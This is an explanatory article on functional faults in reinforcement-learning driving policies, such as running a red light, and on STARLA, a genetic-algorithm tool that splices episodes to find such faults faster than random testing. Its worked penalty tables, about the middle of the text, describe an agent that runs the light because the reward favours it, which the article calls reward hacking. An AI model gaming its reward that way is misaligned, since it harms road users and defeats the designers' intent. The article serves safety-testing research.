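# Functional faults in driving policies, such as running a red light, and how generated episodes reveal them

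## What counts as a functional fault in a driving policy

A driving policy is the function that chooses a car's next action from what the car observes. It is usually a neural network trained on driving experience rather than programmed with handwritten rules. Because the network has no explicit rule for stopping at a red light, engineers have to run the policy to find out whether the car will stop. A functional fault is a run in which the policy brings the car into an unsafe state, for example by entering a junction on a red light, even if the run scores highly on the measure used in training.

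The term "functional fault" comes from software-testing research at the University of Ottawa. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) defined it formally in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* so that they could build STARLA, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm to search for runs with such faults. They argue for testing in simulation because recordings of real systems rarely capture unsafe moments. Even in simulation, testers cannot try every situation a car could meet, because there are too many and each run takes computing time. Testers therefore have to generate the runs most likely to contain a fault, which requires a precise definition of a fault.

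### A car approaching a traffic light

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the action, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards in future. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a junction when the light turns red. The *state* is the situation at that instant: the car's position and speed, the colour of the light and the other traffic. The *action* is what the car does next, such as braking, holding its speed or accelerating. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for every state. After the action, the car is closer to the line and perhaps slower. The policy then picks an action for this new state, and the cycle repeats until the trip ends.

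Zolfagharian and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for decisions in sequence. It has five parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A policy π: S → A assigns an action to each state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the policy is a neural network, the network outputs a probability for each action and the agent takes the most probable one.

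A policy of this kind always takes the same action in the same state, but its surroundings vary. A pedestrian may or may not step out, and the car ahead may or may not brake, so two trips from the same starting point can go differently. A thousand correct stops at a light therefore don't prove that the policy will stop correctly the next time, when the sun may be lower or the queue shorter.

An *episode* is the record of one whole run. It is a finite list of state–action pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, that begins in an initial state and ends in a state where the agent can take no more actions. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. Zolfagharian and colleagues add two conditions. An episode is valid if every state in it is reachable from the initial state under T, and it is executable if the policy would choose the listed action in each of those states. Both conditions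 hold automatically for a recording, but they may fail when a program assembles an episode from pieces. A spliced episode is not evidence of anything if the car jumps from 40 metres before the line to 10 metres past it, or if it accelerates where the policy under test would have braked.

### The formal definitions

The definitions build on a *faulty state*, which is any state in which one of the stated requirements does not hold, whatever reward the agent has collected by then. "The vehicle must not hit obstacles" is the requirement that Zolfagharian and colleagues use to illustrate it. An episode that contains a faulty state is a *functional fault*. An episode whose total reward is at or below a threshold τ is a *reward fault*. (Their wording has "less than" the threshold while their formula includes equality; the formula is the safer guide.)

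Their running example is a car on a motorway with one forward camera. It earns a point for every time step above 60 miles per hour and loses a point for every step below, and the episode ends after ten seconds or at a collision. A collision is a faulty state, so any episode with a collision is a functional fault. If testers set the reward threshold τ at 100, a car that drives at 25 miles per hour throughout without colliding produces a reward fault but not a functional fault.

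The two categories are just as distinct in Cart-Pole, a benchmark in which a cart slides along a track and has to keep a pole upright. Each time step with the pole up earns one point. The episode ends after 200 steps, or when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, or when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. Zolfagharian and colleagues count only the last of these endings as a functional fault, because leaving the track can cause damage, while a falling pole is an ordinary way for a run to finish. A run that drops the pole after 20 steps therefore contains no functional fault, while one that leaves the track after 190 steps does, even though its total of 190 points is well above the average of 124 for the agent they trained.

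What counts as a fault depends on the requirements the testers choose. In Mountain Car, a second benchmark, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb the hill on its right. Zolfagharian and colleagues treated the hill on the left as unsafe and defined crossing the left border as a functional fault. They also gave crossing that border the lowest reward, so the reward discouraged the same behavior that the safety requirement prohibited. In a driving task, the reward and the safety requirements may not agree in this way.

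The definition examines one state at a time, so fitting red-light running into it takes some care. A car in the middle of a junction while its light is red may have entered on green and got stuck behind a queue. The state therefore has to include some history, such as a flag that stores the colour of the light when the front bumper crossed the stop line. The requirement is then that the flag is never red, which a program can test at every step.

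### Why a high reward can hide a red-light run

Zolfagharian (2024) writes in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, the doctoral thesis that contains this work, that a functional fault happens when something the agent does "leads to an unsafe state such as running a red light". A reward fault happens when the car reaches its destination late. He notes that the two often conflict, since a car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and score higher. Even with a penalty for unsafe actions, an episode with a functional fault can still end with an acceptable total reward.

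In an invented example, the total reward for a trip is 100 minus the travel time in seconds. The trip takes 60 seconds if the car never waits, and stopping at the one red light on the way adds 30 seconds. A car that runs the light gets a reward of 100 − 60 = 40, while a car that stops gets 100 − 90 = 10. The designers notice the problem and subtract a penalty whenever the car runs the light.

| Penalty for running the light | Total if the car runs it | Total if the car stops | Higher total |
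|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | running |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | running |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 35 | 5 | 10 | stopping |

If a car earns 40 points and loses 20 for running a red light, it still finishes with 20 points, ahead of the careful car's 10. Only a penalty above 30 would put the careful car ahead. Suppose the designers keep the penalty at 20 and set the threshold for a reward fault at 15. The careful car falls below the threshold, so its episode counts as a reward fault. The car that ran the light scores above it, so its episode is a functional fault but not a reward fault. A tester who sorted episodes by score alone would therefore flag the careful car and miss the one that ran the light.

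The figure of 30 is the length of the wait in seconds, because a penalty deters the car only if it exceeds the time saved by running the light. Waits vary, so a penalty of 35 fails at a junction with a 50-second wait, where running the light earns 5 and stopping earns −10. The problem is worse if the designers penalise only crashes and leave the red light out of the reward. If one red-light run in a hundred ends in a crash, the crash penalty has to exceed 3,000 points before stopping for a 30-second wait earns more on average. This is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that its designers did not intend.

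A large enough penalty corrects the incentive, but training may still fail to find the policy that earns the most reward. A policy may run a red light despite a heavy penalty because it encountered too few similar lights in training. So functional faults can come from a bad reward or from imperfect learning, and the episode looks the same in both cases. Zolfagharian and colleagues test only for functional faults, which they regard as the more critical type, and leave detecting reward faults to later work.

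### Three meanings of "fault"

The word "fault" has three senses in this literature, sometimes within a page of each other. Zolfagharian and colleagues first define a fault as a problem in the policy that may lead the agent to fail. They then say that a functional fault "happens" when the agent takes an action that leads to an unsafe state, which makes the fault an event at a particular moment. In their formal definition, the fault is the whole episode that contains the faulty state.

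The difference between a defect and a faulty episode affects how one counts faults. Suppose a network mistakes a red light for a green one whenever the sun is low behind it. This single defect can produce a faulty episode at every west-facing junction in the evening, so a test campaign might report hundreds of functional faults that all disappear after one round of retraining. A testing tool that reports more faults than a rival has found more faulty episodes, but not necessarily more defects. Somebody has to look for common causes among the episodes to find out how many defects there are.

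The action sense has its own difficulty, since the harmful action is often hard to locate. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 16 metres to stop. Ten metres from the line, the policy can no longer keep the car out of the junction, and the decision that led to the violation came a second or so earlier. The episode sense avoids this problem because a program can scan the recorded states for one that breaks the requirement and mark the episode, without working out which action was to blame. This is a great advantage for testing and a good reason to reserve "functional fault" for the episode and to call the flaw in the network a defect.

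Older work on dependable computing uses the words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms that engineers still use. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of the error. In the low-sun example, the fault is in the network's trained weights. It lies dormant through the morning, and the evening sun activates it. The error is the internal value "green" where the correct value is "red". The failure occurs when the car crosses the line.

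In this vocabulary, running a red light is a failure, and calling it a functional fault gives the effect the name of its cause. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses the term in the older sense. It defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of an internal state, and "faulty" describes an item that has a fault. An engineer trained in this usage would call the policy faulty and would be puzzled to hear an episode described that way.

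Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never lead to a failure. If another car has already stopped at the line, the ego vehicle (the car under test) will stop behind it even though its network has read the red light as green. The episode then shows no violation, although the defect remains. They also observe that most of the faults that remain in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside demand, which engineers struggle to reproduce. This is the practical reason for generating episodes on purpose, since ordinary driving may go a long time without combining a low sun, an empty lane and a red light.

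According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The car in the worked example with the penalty of 20 fails this way. A policy that runs the light there is optimal under the reward its designers wrote, so the fault, in the classical sense, is in the reward.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies in the car-safety standards

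The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the causes of dangerous behaviour in road vehicles between two standards. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, through either random hardware failures or systematic ones. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers systems that can behave dangerously without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. The causes it lists include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, lack of robustness to varying sensor input and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. ISO notes that these matter particularly where a system uses machine learning.

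Suppose three cars run the same red light. In the first, a memory chip has failed and the camera image is frozen. In the second, a programmer has swapped two variables in the module that reads signals. In the third, the hardware and code work as designed, but the network never learned to recognise a red light against a low sun. ISO 26262 covers the first two cases. ISO 21448 covers the third and calls its cause a functional insufficiency. Under this standard, an insufficiency can be in the specification, such as a reward that makes running the light worthwhile, or in performance, such as the network's failure to recognise the light against a low sun.

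Most functional faults in a learned policy will have causes of this second, ISO 21448 kind. The terms are easy to confuse, because a "functional fault" in the Ottawa sense is mostly not a matter for "functional safety" in the ISO sense. The border between the two standards is not always sharp either, and one could argue for either one if a bug in the training software corrupts the weights. Whether an episode contains a functional fault depends on its states and not on their cause, so the verdict is the same for all three cars.

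ISO 21448 also covers scenarios known and unknown to developers in separate clauses, and calls for an evaluation of the risk that remains from the unknown ones. Methods that generate fault-revealing episodes are most relevant to that evaluation, since each new red-light run they find makes a previously unknown dangerous scenario known. ISO has listed the 2022 edition for revision since October 2025.

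In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) use "fault" differently, to mean problems that testers deliberately inject into the sensors or computers, such as late or missing camera frames, misaligned sensors and flipped processor bits.

### Oracles, and why the reward makes a poor one

Every test needs an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether a run passed. Mazouni and colleagues, who reviewed 18 papers on the testing and verification of neural-network policies, describe it as the expected correct output for a given input and mention several ways to obtain one. The most direct is to turn a safety requirement into a program that checks after each simulated step whether the car has crossed the line on red.

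When nobody can state the correct answer in advance, testers can compare runs. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should make no difference and check that the output stays the same. One system in the review redraws road scenes with rain or snow and checks that the network's driving output doesn't change. In differential testing, testers give the same input to more than one system and check whether the outputs differ. Neither method is much help with red lights. A policy that runs the light in both sunshine and rain passes the metamorphic test, and two policies that learned from the same bad reward may well both run it, so their outputs wouldn't differ.

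The simulator already computes a total reward for each trip, but this total is an unreliable oracle because it mixes the red light with everything else that happened, and no single cut-off can separate them. With the earlier invented numbers and a penalty of 35, running the light earns 5 and stopping earns 10, so a threshold of 7 sorts the two cars correctly. If roadworks add 10 seconds to the trip of the car that stops, its total drops to 0, and any threshold that catches the car that ran the light also catches the one that stopped. If the route is instead shortened so that the trip takes 40 seconds without a wait, running the light earns 25 and passes the threshold of 7.

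Testing a policy against the reward it was trained on is also circular, because the test cannot expose a mistake in the reward. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward favours. If the designers set the penalty for running a red light too low, the policy learns to run the light, and the same reward then scores that episode highly.

If running a red light carried an enormous penalty, say 10,000 points, any very low total reward would indicate a red-light run. But the simulator must detect that the car crossed on red before it can subtract the points, and that detection is already the oracle. The total only gives the same result in a form that is harder to read. The reward can still hint at where to look: STARLA uses a low total as one sign that an episode may be close to a fault, and uses the requirement to decide whether a fault occurred.

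Writing an explicit requirement means deciding which part of the car must cross which line for the car to have "entered" the junction, and whether a right turn on red after a full stop is acceptable, as it is in most American states. The oracle should also take the colour of the light from the simulator, not from the policy's camera image, because a lorry can hide a red light from the camera.

Traffic law is one source of requirements, and an episode in which the ego vehicle breaks a written rule is a *violation*. Violations and functional faults overlap but are not the same. A car that stops with its bumper just over the stop line may break the law without endangering anyone, and driving into a stalled van on a green light is unsafe even though the car has disobeyed no signal. Either label can apply even when a better policy would not have avoided the outcome. If the light changes when the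 car is already too close to stop, the episode still contains a faulty state, so a tester who wants to blame the policy must also show that the car could have stopped in time.

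## Searching for faulty episodes with a genetic algorithm: STARLA

STARLA cuts and rejoins recordings of ordinary runs and keeps the combinations most likely to contain an unsafe state. It runs most of these combinations in the simulator only at the end, to find out which of them can actually happen. It waits because scoring a spliced recording takes almost no computing time, while every simulated run takes computing time and counts against the testing budget, which is the number of episodes a tester can execute.

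STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a fitness function, creates new candidates by combining and altering the good ones, and repeats the process over a number of generations. In STARLA, each candidate is an episode, and each state–action pair in it is a gene. Zolfagharian and colleagues limited the search to ten generations.

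STARLA works only with agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and always choose the same action in the same state. The reward must also be more than pass or fail, because the search uses it for direction. The STARLA paper describes the method as "data-box", meaning that the tester needs the agent's training data but not its internals. This label slightly understates the access required, since the tool also needs the value that the network assigns to every available action, which a supplier may not want to share.

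### The starting population and the three scores

The starting population comes from random testing. The tester starts the agent from randomly chosen initial states, varies whatever the simulator allows (the car's position, the weather, the time of day) and stores the episodes. Every episode e then gets three scores, and lower is better for all of them:

f₁(e) = total reward of e

f₂(e) = 1 − P(e contains a functional fault)

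f₃(e) = average over all steps i of [ P(aᵢ | sᵢ) − highest P(a | sᵢ) among the other actions a ]

The reward score f₁ relies on unsafe driving earning a low reward. This is reasonable if the designers penalised, say, driving close to the edge of the lane. It fails in the earlier example, where the car that runs a red light loses 20 points but still finishes with 20, while the careful car finishes with 10. There, f₁ would steer the search towards the careful car. The score has a similar weakness in Cart-Pole, where a low total only means a short run, which may have ended with a fallen pole and no functional fault. It suits Mountain Car better because crossing the left border earns the lowest reward.

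The fault-probability score f₂ is meant to fill this gap. A classifier trained on earlier episodes estimates the probability that an episode contains a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that collects points for driving above 60 miles per hour but goes so fast that it becomes hard to control, which gives it a high probability of a collision despite its high reward.

The certainty score f₃ measures how clearly the agent preferred the actions it took. At each step, the margin is the probability of the chosen action minus that of the runner-up, and f₃ is the average margin over the episode. If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 in the first step, 0.60 and 0.40 in the second, and 0.52 and 0.48 in the third, the margins are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.04, and f₃ is about 0.35. Where the margin is small, a slight change to the state may lead the agent to choose a different action,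 which makes the episode a good candidate for alteration. However, the average can hide a single uncertain step, even an important one. If a car's margin is 0.80 for 199 steps and 0.01 for one step at a traffic light, f₃ is still about 0.80.

Testers also set a threshold for each score. The reward threshold was 70 points on Cart-Pole and −180 on Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues used experiments to choose thresholds of 95% for fault probability and 0.04 for certainty. The search archives any episode that meets at least one threshold, and stops early if it has met all of them. The researchers acknowledge that harder problems may need more tuning, which random testing doesn't require.

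### Grouping states by their Q-values

To estimate fault probabilities, the classifier has to recognise when two episodes pass through similar states. Two episodes seldom share exactly the same state, because the recordings contained about 250,000 different states for Cart-Pole and about 270,000 for Mountain Car. STARLA therefore groups states by their *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes that action and continues to the end of the episode. Both agents in the study were deep Q-networks, which output one Q-value per action and take the action with the highest value.

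Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same *abstract state* if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

The brackets mean "round up to the next whole number", and d is the width of the buckets that the formula sorts the Q-values into. In the following invented example, a car can either brake or accelerate, and d is 1.

| State | Q(brake) | Q(accelerate) | Buckets | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
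| A | 7.2 | 6.9 | 8, 7 | brake |
| B | 7.9 | 6.1 | 8, 7 | brake |
| C | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8, 8 | accelerate |
| D | 7.9 | 7.2 | 8, 8 | brake |

States A and B fall into one abstract state, and the agent brakes in both. States C and D also fall into one abstract state, but the agent accelerates in C and brakes in D. This contradicts the statement by Zolfagharian and colleagues that the agent selects the same action in all the states within an abstract state. The statement is true whenever only one action is in the highest bucket. It can fail when two actions tie for the highest bucket, which tends to happen where the agent is nearly undecided, the situations f₃ is supposed to find. The two actions are also 0.3 apart in state A and 1.8 apart in state B, which contradicts their further claim that the agent is equally certain in matched states.

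Buckets put each state in exactly one group, but their borders are arbitrary, so Q-values of 6.99 and 7.01 end up in different buckets. A simpler rule would treat two states as similar if their Q-values differ by less than some tolerance, but this doesn't form clean groups. With a tolerance of 0.7, a Q-value of 7.0 matches 7.6 and 7.6 matches 8.2, but 7.0 doesn't match 8.2.

Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that if the agent has learned the same Q-values for two states, it perceives them as the same, so a tester can treat them as the same too. This argument is good for predicting what the agent will do next, but weaker for predicting whether harm will follow. In the earlier example, a network mistakes a red light for a green one when the sun is low, and gives it the Q-values of a green light. STARLA then maps both states to the same abstract state, so the classifier receives the same input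 for a lawful crossing as for a red-light run.

The STARLA paper checks some of its groups and finds that the states in each have similar positions, speeds and angles. This is reassuring for Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, but in both benchmarks the agent receives exact readings of position and speed, so it can't mistake one thing for another as a camera-based driving policy can.

### Predicting a fault without running the episode

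The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that are each trained on a random part of the data and whose predictions are combined by vote. It takes each episode as a row of 0s and 1s with one entry per abstract state. An entry is 1 if the episode passed through that state at least once. If there were only five abstract states, an episode that visited the first, third and fourth would become (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

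This row leaves out the order of the visits. Order can matter a great deal at a junction, because entering after the light turns red is a violation, while entering before it does usually isn't. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried sequences of abstract states, but accuracy improved only slightly, so they kept the simpler version. Their two benchmarks may not have contained faults that depend on order.

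The data for training and testing the forest combined random runs of the finished agent with episodes from when the agent was still learning. Early learning episodes are a poor guide to the finished policy because the agent was then trying actions at random, so STARLA drew learning episode i of n with probability i / (1 + 2 + … + n). With 1,000 episodes, the last is a thousand times as likely to be drawn as the first. The Cart-Pole data had 2,111 episodes, 733 of them faulty, and the Mountain Car data had 2,260, 456 of them faulty. STARLA trained the forest on 70% of each set and measured its accuracy on the other 30%.

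| Benchmark | Bucket width d | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| Cart-Pole | 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| Cart-Pole | 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| Cart-Pole | 5 | 134 | 84% |
| Cart-Pole | 100 | 4 | 77% |
| Mountain Car | 0.005 | 256,826 | 79% |
| Mountain Car | 0.5 | 83,887 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 500 | 93 | 99% |
| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 9 | 93% |

With the narrowest buckets, the forest was about as accurate as a program that labelled every episode fault-free, which would have been right for about 65% of the Cart-Pole episodes and 80% of the Mountain Car episodes. Very wide buckets also reduce accuracy because they group safe and dangerous states together. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a width of 1 for Cart-Pole and 500 for Mountain Car.

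The bucket widths for Mountain Car are hard to reconcile with its rewards. The car loses one point per step for at most 200 steps, so even with another 200 points off for crossing the left border, no correct Q-value could be much below −400. Buckets 500 wide should then put nearly every state in the same group, yet there were 93 groups, and still nine when the buckets were 10,000 wide. If every Q-value were smaller than 10,000 in size, the three actions could produce at most eight groups. Unless the tool rescaled the Q-values first, some were far larger in size than any total reward the car could collect, so they weren't good estimates of future reward. They evidently still helped the forest tell faulty episodes from sound ones.

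The forest also ignores abstract states missing from its training data. In further runs, the Cart-Pole agent encountered 209 new abstract states on average, compared with 1,035 known ones. On Mountain Car, there were 8 new states and 93 known ones.

### Cutting, joining and altering episodes

Crossover makes two new episodes out of two old ones. STARLA picks a parent by tournament, drawing a few episodes at random and favouring those with better scores. It then picks a random step in the parent as the cutting point and searches the population for a second episode, the match, that passes through the same abstract state. If it finds none, it starts again with another parent.

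Call the state at the cutting point s_f in the parent and s′_v in the match. The parent has m steps and the match has n. The two offspring are

Offspring 1 = (s₁, a₁), …, (s_f−1, a_f−1), (s′_v, a′_v), …, (s′_n, a′_n)

Offspring 2 = (s′₁, a′₁), …, (s′_v−1, a′_v−1), (s_f, a_f), …, (s_m, a_m)

Each new episode has the beginning of one old episode and the end of the other. For example, the parent might have 100 steps and be cut at step 60, while the match has 80 steps and reaches the shared abstract state at step 30. Offspring 1 then has the first 59 steps of the parent and the last 51 of the match, which makes 110 steps. Offspring 2 has the first 29 steps of the match and the last 41 of the parent, which makes 70.

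The pseudocode in the journal version differs from these equations, which are the better guide to how crossover is meant to work. Its last assignment completes the second offspring with the beginning of the match instead of the end. This looks like a misprint, and Zolfagharian corrects it in his thesis. But the pseudocode in both the journal version and the thesis cuts the two episodes at the same step number. In the example above, that would join step 59 of the parent to step 60 of the match, even though the states there may not be similar.

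An offspring is only a guess at what the agent might do. It joins parts of two episodes at states that the agent values similarly, but the car may not be able to get from the last state before the join to the first state after it. STARLA doesn't run the offspring at this point. It calculates their total reward from the recorded pairs and uses the forest to estimate their fault probability. In both benchmarks the fault comes at the end of an episode, so an offspring that takes its ending from a faulty episode repeats a fault that testers already know, with a new sequence of states leading to it. STARLA can therefore find many faulty episodes more easily than many distinct faults.

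Mutation, by contrast, runs the agent. STARLA picks an episode by tournament, picks a random step and makes a small, realistic change to the state there. For a car with a camera, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest changing the brightness or contrast of the image, adding tiny black rectangles to represent dust on the lens, or changing the weather. On Cart-Pole, they slightly shift the position, speed or angle of the pole. The agent then reacts to the altered state, and the simulator produces the rest of the episode. If a fault occurs, the tester observes it directly. Mutations are rare enough for these runs to be practical. An average search ran 128 mutated episodes on Cart-Pole and 139 on Mountain Car.

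The STARLA paper criticises adversarial attacks, in which testers disturb what an agent observes to mislead it, for producing unrealistic states. Mutation also disturbs the agent's observations, but the tester chooses changes that could happen on a real road. Deciding which changes are realistic takes judgement. The same code could produce a dusty lens or a black rectangle that happens to cover the red lamp of a traffic light, but the rectangle is much less plausible.

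### Deciding which episodes survive

After each round, STARLA selects which episodes to keep using three scores, which can rank the episodes differently. It does this with the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA), which other researchers designed to generate software tests. The invented example below uses Cart-Pole episodes, for which the thresholds are 70 for reward, 0.05 for f₂ (a fault probability of 95%) and 0.04 for certainty.

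| Episode | f₁ (reward) | f₂ (1 − fault probability) | f₃ (certainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Q | 150 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| R | 140 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| S | 90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T | 160 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Standard methods compare episodes by *dominance*. One episode dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. P, Q, R and S all dominate T, but none of them dominates another, so a standard method would rank those four equally. MOSA puts P, Q and R ahead of S because each of them is the best on one score. Testers want an episode that fails, no matter which score led them to it, so they don't want a compromise like S. P, Q and R each meet a threshold and go into the archive.

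MOSA also works well with many scores at once. To look for several kinds of fault, such as collisions and running red lights, testers can train a predictor for each and add its output as another score. Zolfagharian and colleagues proposed this but tested only one kind of fault per benchmark.

### Running the final episodes

At the end of the search, the tester runs the surviving episodes to see whether they are real. The simulator starts in the episode's first state, and the run continues as long as the agent picks the actions listed in the episode. If the agent picks a different action, STARLA replaces the state the agent observes with the one from the episode and lets the agent choose again. If the agent still doesn't pick the listed action, the tester discards the episode. Only episodes that reach the end and contain a fault count as results.

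One objection to the replacement step is that the agent isn't responding to the situation it is actually in. Suppose a car would brake for a red light, but the spliced episode lists "accelerate". STARLA then shows the car a slightly different scene, and the car accelerates into the junction on red. The episode shows that the policy fails when its observation is off by a certain amount. This is useful to know, but it is a finding about robustness. Zolfagharian and colleagues say they want to test whether a policy meets its requirements, which they distinguish from testing robustness.

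They reply that the environment is random anyway, that the substituted states are real ones the simulator produced earlier, and that real sensors are imperfect. They also measured the *cosine distance* between the deviating states and their replacements. It was at most 0.25 for 94% of these states on Cart-Pole and 99% on Mountain Car.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Cosine distance treats each state as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows, ignoring their lengths. A distance of 0.25 allows an angle of about 41 degrees. In Mountain Car, a state consists of a position, which runs from −1.2 at the left border to about 0.6, and a speed, which never exceeds 0.07, so position almost entirely determines the angle. For example, one car may be at −1.1, close to the dangerous border, and moving right at 0.03, while another is at −0.3, on the other side of the valley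 floor, and moving left at 0.03. Their cosine distance is about 0.008. If the distances were calculated from raw readings, a figure of 99% within 0.25 was close to guaranteed.

The reply's reasoning is more convincing than its numbers. Small sensor errors happen, and a policy that fails because of one has a weakness that engineers should fix. The paper also describes deviations as infrequent. To settle the question, a tester could report separately how many faulty episodes ran without any replacement and how many needed it.

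### Results against random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the whole search 20 times on each benchmark. For comparison, they drew 100 random samples from a pool of ordinary random runs, each with as many episodes as STARLA's budget allowed. They calculated this budget in two ways. The first counts only the mutated episodes and the final runs. It leaves out the starting population, either because a supplier delivers it with the agent or because simulator runs take few resources compared with later tests on real hardware. The second assumes that the tester has to produce the starting population, so it adds 1,500 runs to the budget and counts the faults in them towards STARLA's total.

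| Benchmark | Starting runs | Budget | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

STARLA found more faulty episodes in all four comparisons, and the probability of differences this large arising by chance was far below 1% in a statistical test. The advantage is modest, though, particularly on Mountain Car, and it is smaller whenever the starting runs count toward the testing budget.

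The search also overestimates how many of its candidates are faulty. On Mountain Car it produced an average of 2,809 episodes that were predicted to be faulty, but the final runs confirmed a total of 466 faults, about one in six of the episodes executed. Yet the forest had classified 99% of its test episodes correctly. The difference probably arises because the test episodes were ordinary recordings, while the candidates were splices that the search had selected because the forest rated them as faulty. Such selection favours episodes that the forest gets wrong. Some splices must also have failed to produce a fault because the agent did not follow them.

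Random testing needs no training data, classifier or tuning. STARLA took an average of 89 minutes per search on Cart-Pole and 65 minutes on Mountain Car, and the budget doesn't include this time. At the rate random testing was finding faults on Cart-Pole, it would have needed about 1,760 more runs to find as many as STARLA. In a simulator this simple, those runs may well take less time than the search. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might do better where simulation is fast, and expect their method to be worthwhile where each run takes a lot of computation.

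A greater limitation is that faults were easy to find. In random testing, the Cart-Pole agent failed in 1,789 of 5,441 episodes, about a third. The STARLA paper attributes this to the standard reward, which does nothing to keep the cart on the track, and predicts far fewer faults in real agents. Better training alone makes faults much rarer. For a later experiment, Zolfagharian trained a Cart-Pole agent for 70,000 steps instead of 50,000. Its average reward rose from 124 to 193, and only 215 of 2,200 random episodes were unsafe, about a tenth.

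A driving policy fit for the road should rarely run a red light. If it did so once in 1,000 trips, a starting population of 1,500 runs would contain one or two examples, whereas the forest in the Cart-Pole experiment learned from about 510 faulty episodes. Testers could add faulty episodes from the agent's training period, as in the STARLA experiments, but those come from a worse policy with different habits. On Cart-Pole, the forest's accuracy began to fall when it had fewer than 670 episodes, faulty or not, to learn from. STARLA led with starting populations of 500, 1,050 and 3,000, so the method tolerates small populations, at least where faults are common.

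Neither benchmark is a realistic driving task. Mountain Car involves a car but no road, traffic or signals. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute the choice to the computation required and the lack of publicly available realistic agents. Their results support the claim that splicing and prediction can beat random testing by a tenth to a third on small problems with frequent faults, but they don't show whether the method would find a rare fault such as running a red light.

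### Rules that describe the faulty episodes

A list of 2,000 faulty episodes isn't much use to an engineer who doesn't know what they have in common, so Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty episodes from sound ones. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, in this case about which abstract states an episode passed through. Each path that ends in "faulty" can be read as a rule.

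On Cart-Pole, the rules had a median precision of 98.75%, meaning that nearly all the episodes they labelled faulty were faulty, and a median recall of 98.90%, meaning that they caught nearly all the faulty ones. On Mountain Car the figures were 96.25% and 93%. These figures may overstate how well the rules identify danger, because the faulty episodes came from STARLA and the sound ones from random runs. A tree could therefore score well just by telling the two sources apart. Offspring of the same parents also share long stretches, so near-copies of an episode can appear in both the training and test data. Testing the rules on faulty episodes from fresh random runs would be fairer.

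One rule, R1, labels a Cart-Pole episode faulty if it passes through abstract states 12 and 23 and never through abstract state 5. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push the cart to the right to catch the pole, which sends the cart off the track. In state 5, the cart is also right of centre, but it has more room and the pole is nearly upright, so the agent can still recover.

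Zolfagharian and colleagues write that in this position the agent "has no choice" but to push right. If so, the agent must have gone wrong before the final push, like the car in the earlier example that is ten metres from a red light and can no longer stop.

The agent could, however, push left and let the pole fall, which by the paper's definition isn't a functional fault. Pushing right keeps the pole up a little longer, and each extra step earns a point. If only the safety requirement counts, the last push may be the faulty action after all, provided that pushing left would still have kept the cart on the track until the pole fell. But the whole task is to keep the pole up and stay on the track, and by that standard the mistake came earlier, when the agent let the cart drift towards the edge with the pole leaning the same way.

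R1 doesn't show which of these readings is correct, because it only records which states an episode visited. A tester could find out by working backwards from the last step, each time restoring the state, making the agent take the other action and then letting the policy continue. This would identify the last step at which a different action would have avoided the fault. Since the environment is random, each step would need several runs. An episode of 120 steps with two possible actions and ten repeats takes up to 1,200 runs, which is too many to do for every fault but feasible for a few typical ones.

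Tappler and colleagues use a related method. It backtracks through an agent's environment to find boundary states, where a wrong action can lead to an unsafe state, and then tests the agent there. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that this method has to try all actions repeatedly and must first find a run that completes the task and contains the relevant boundary states.

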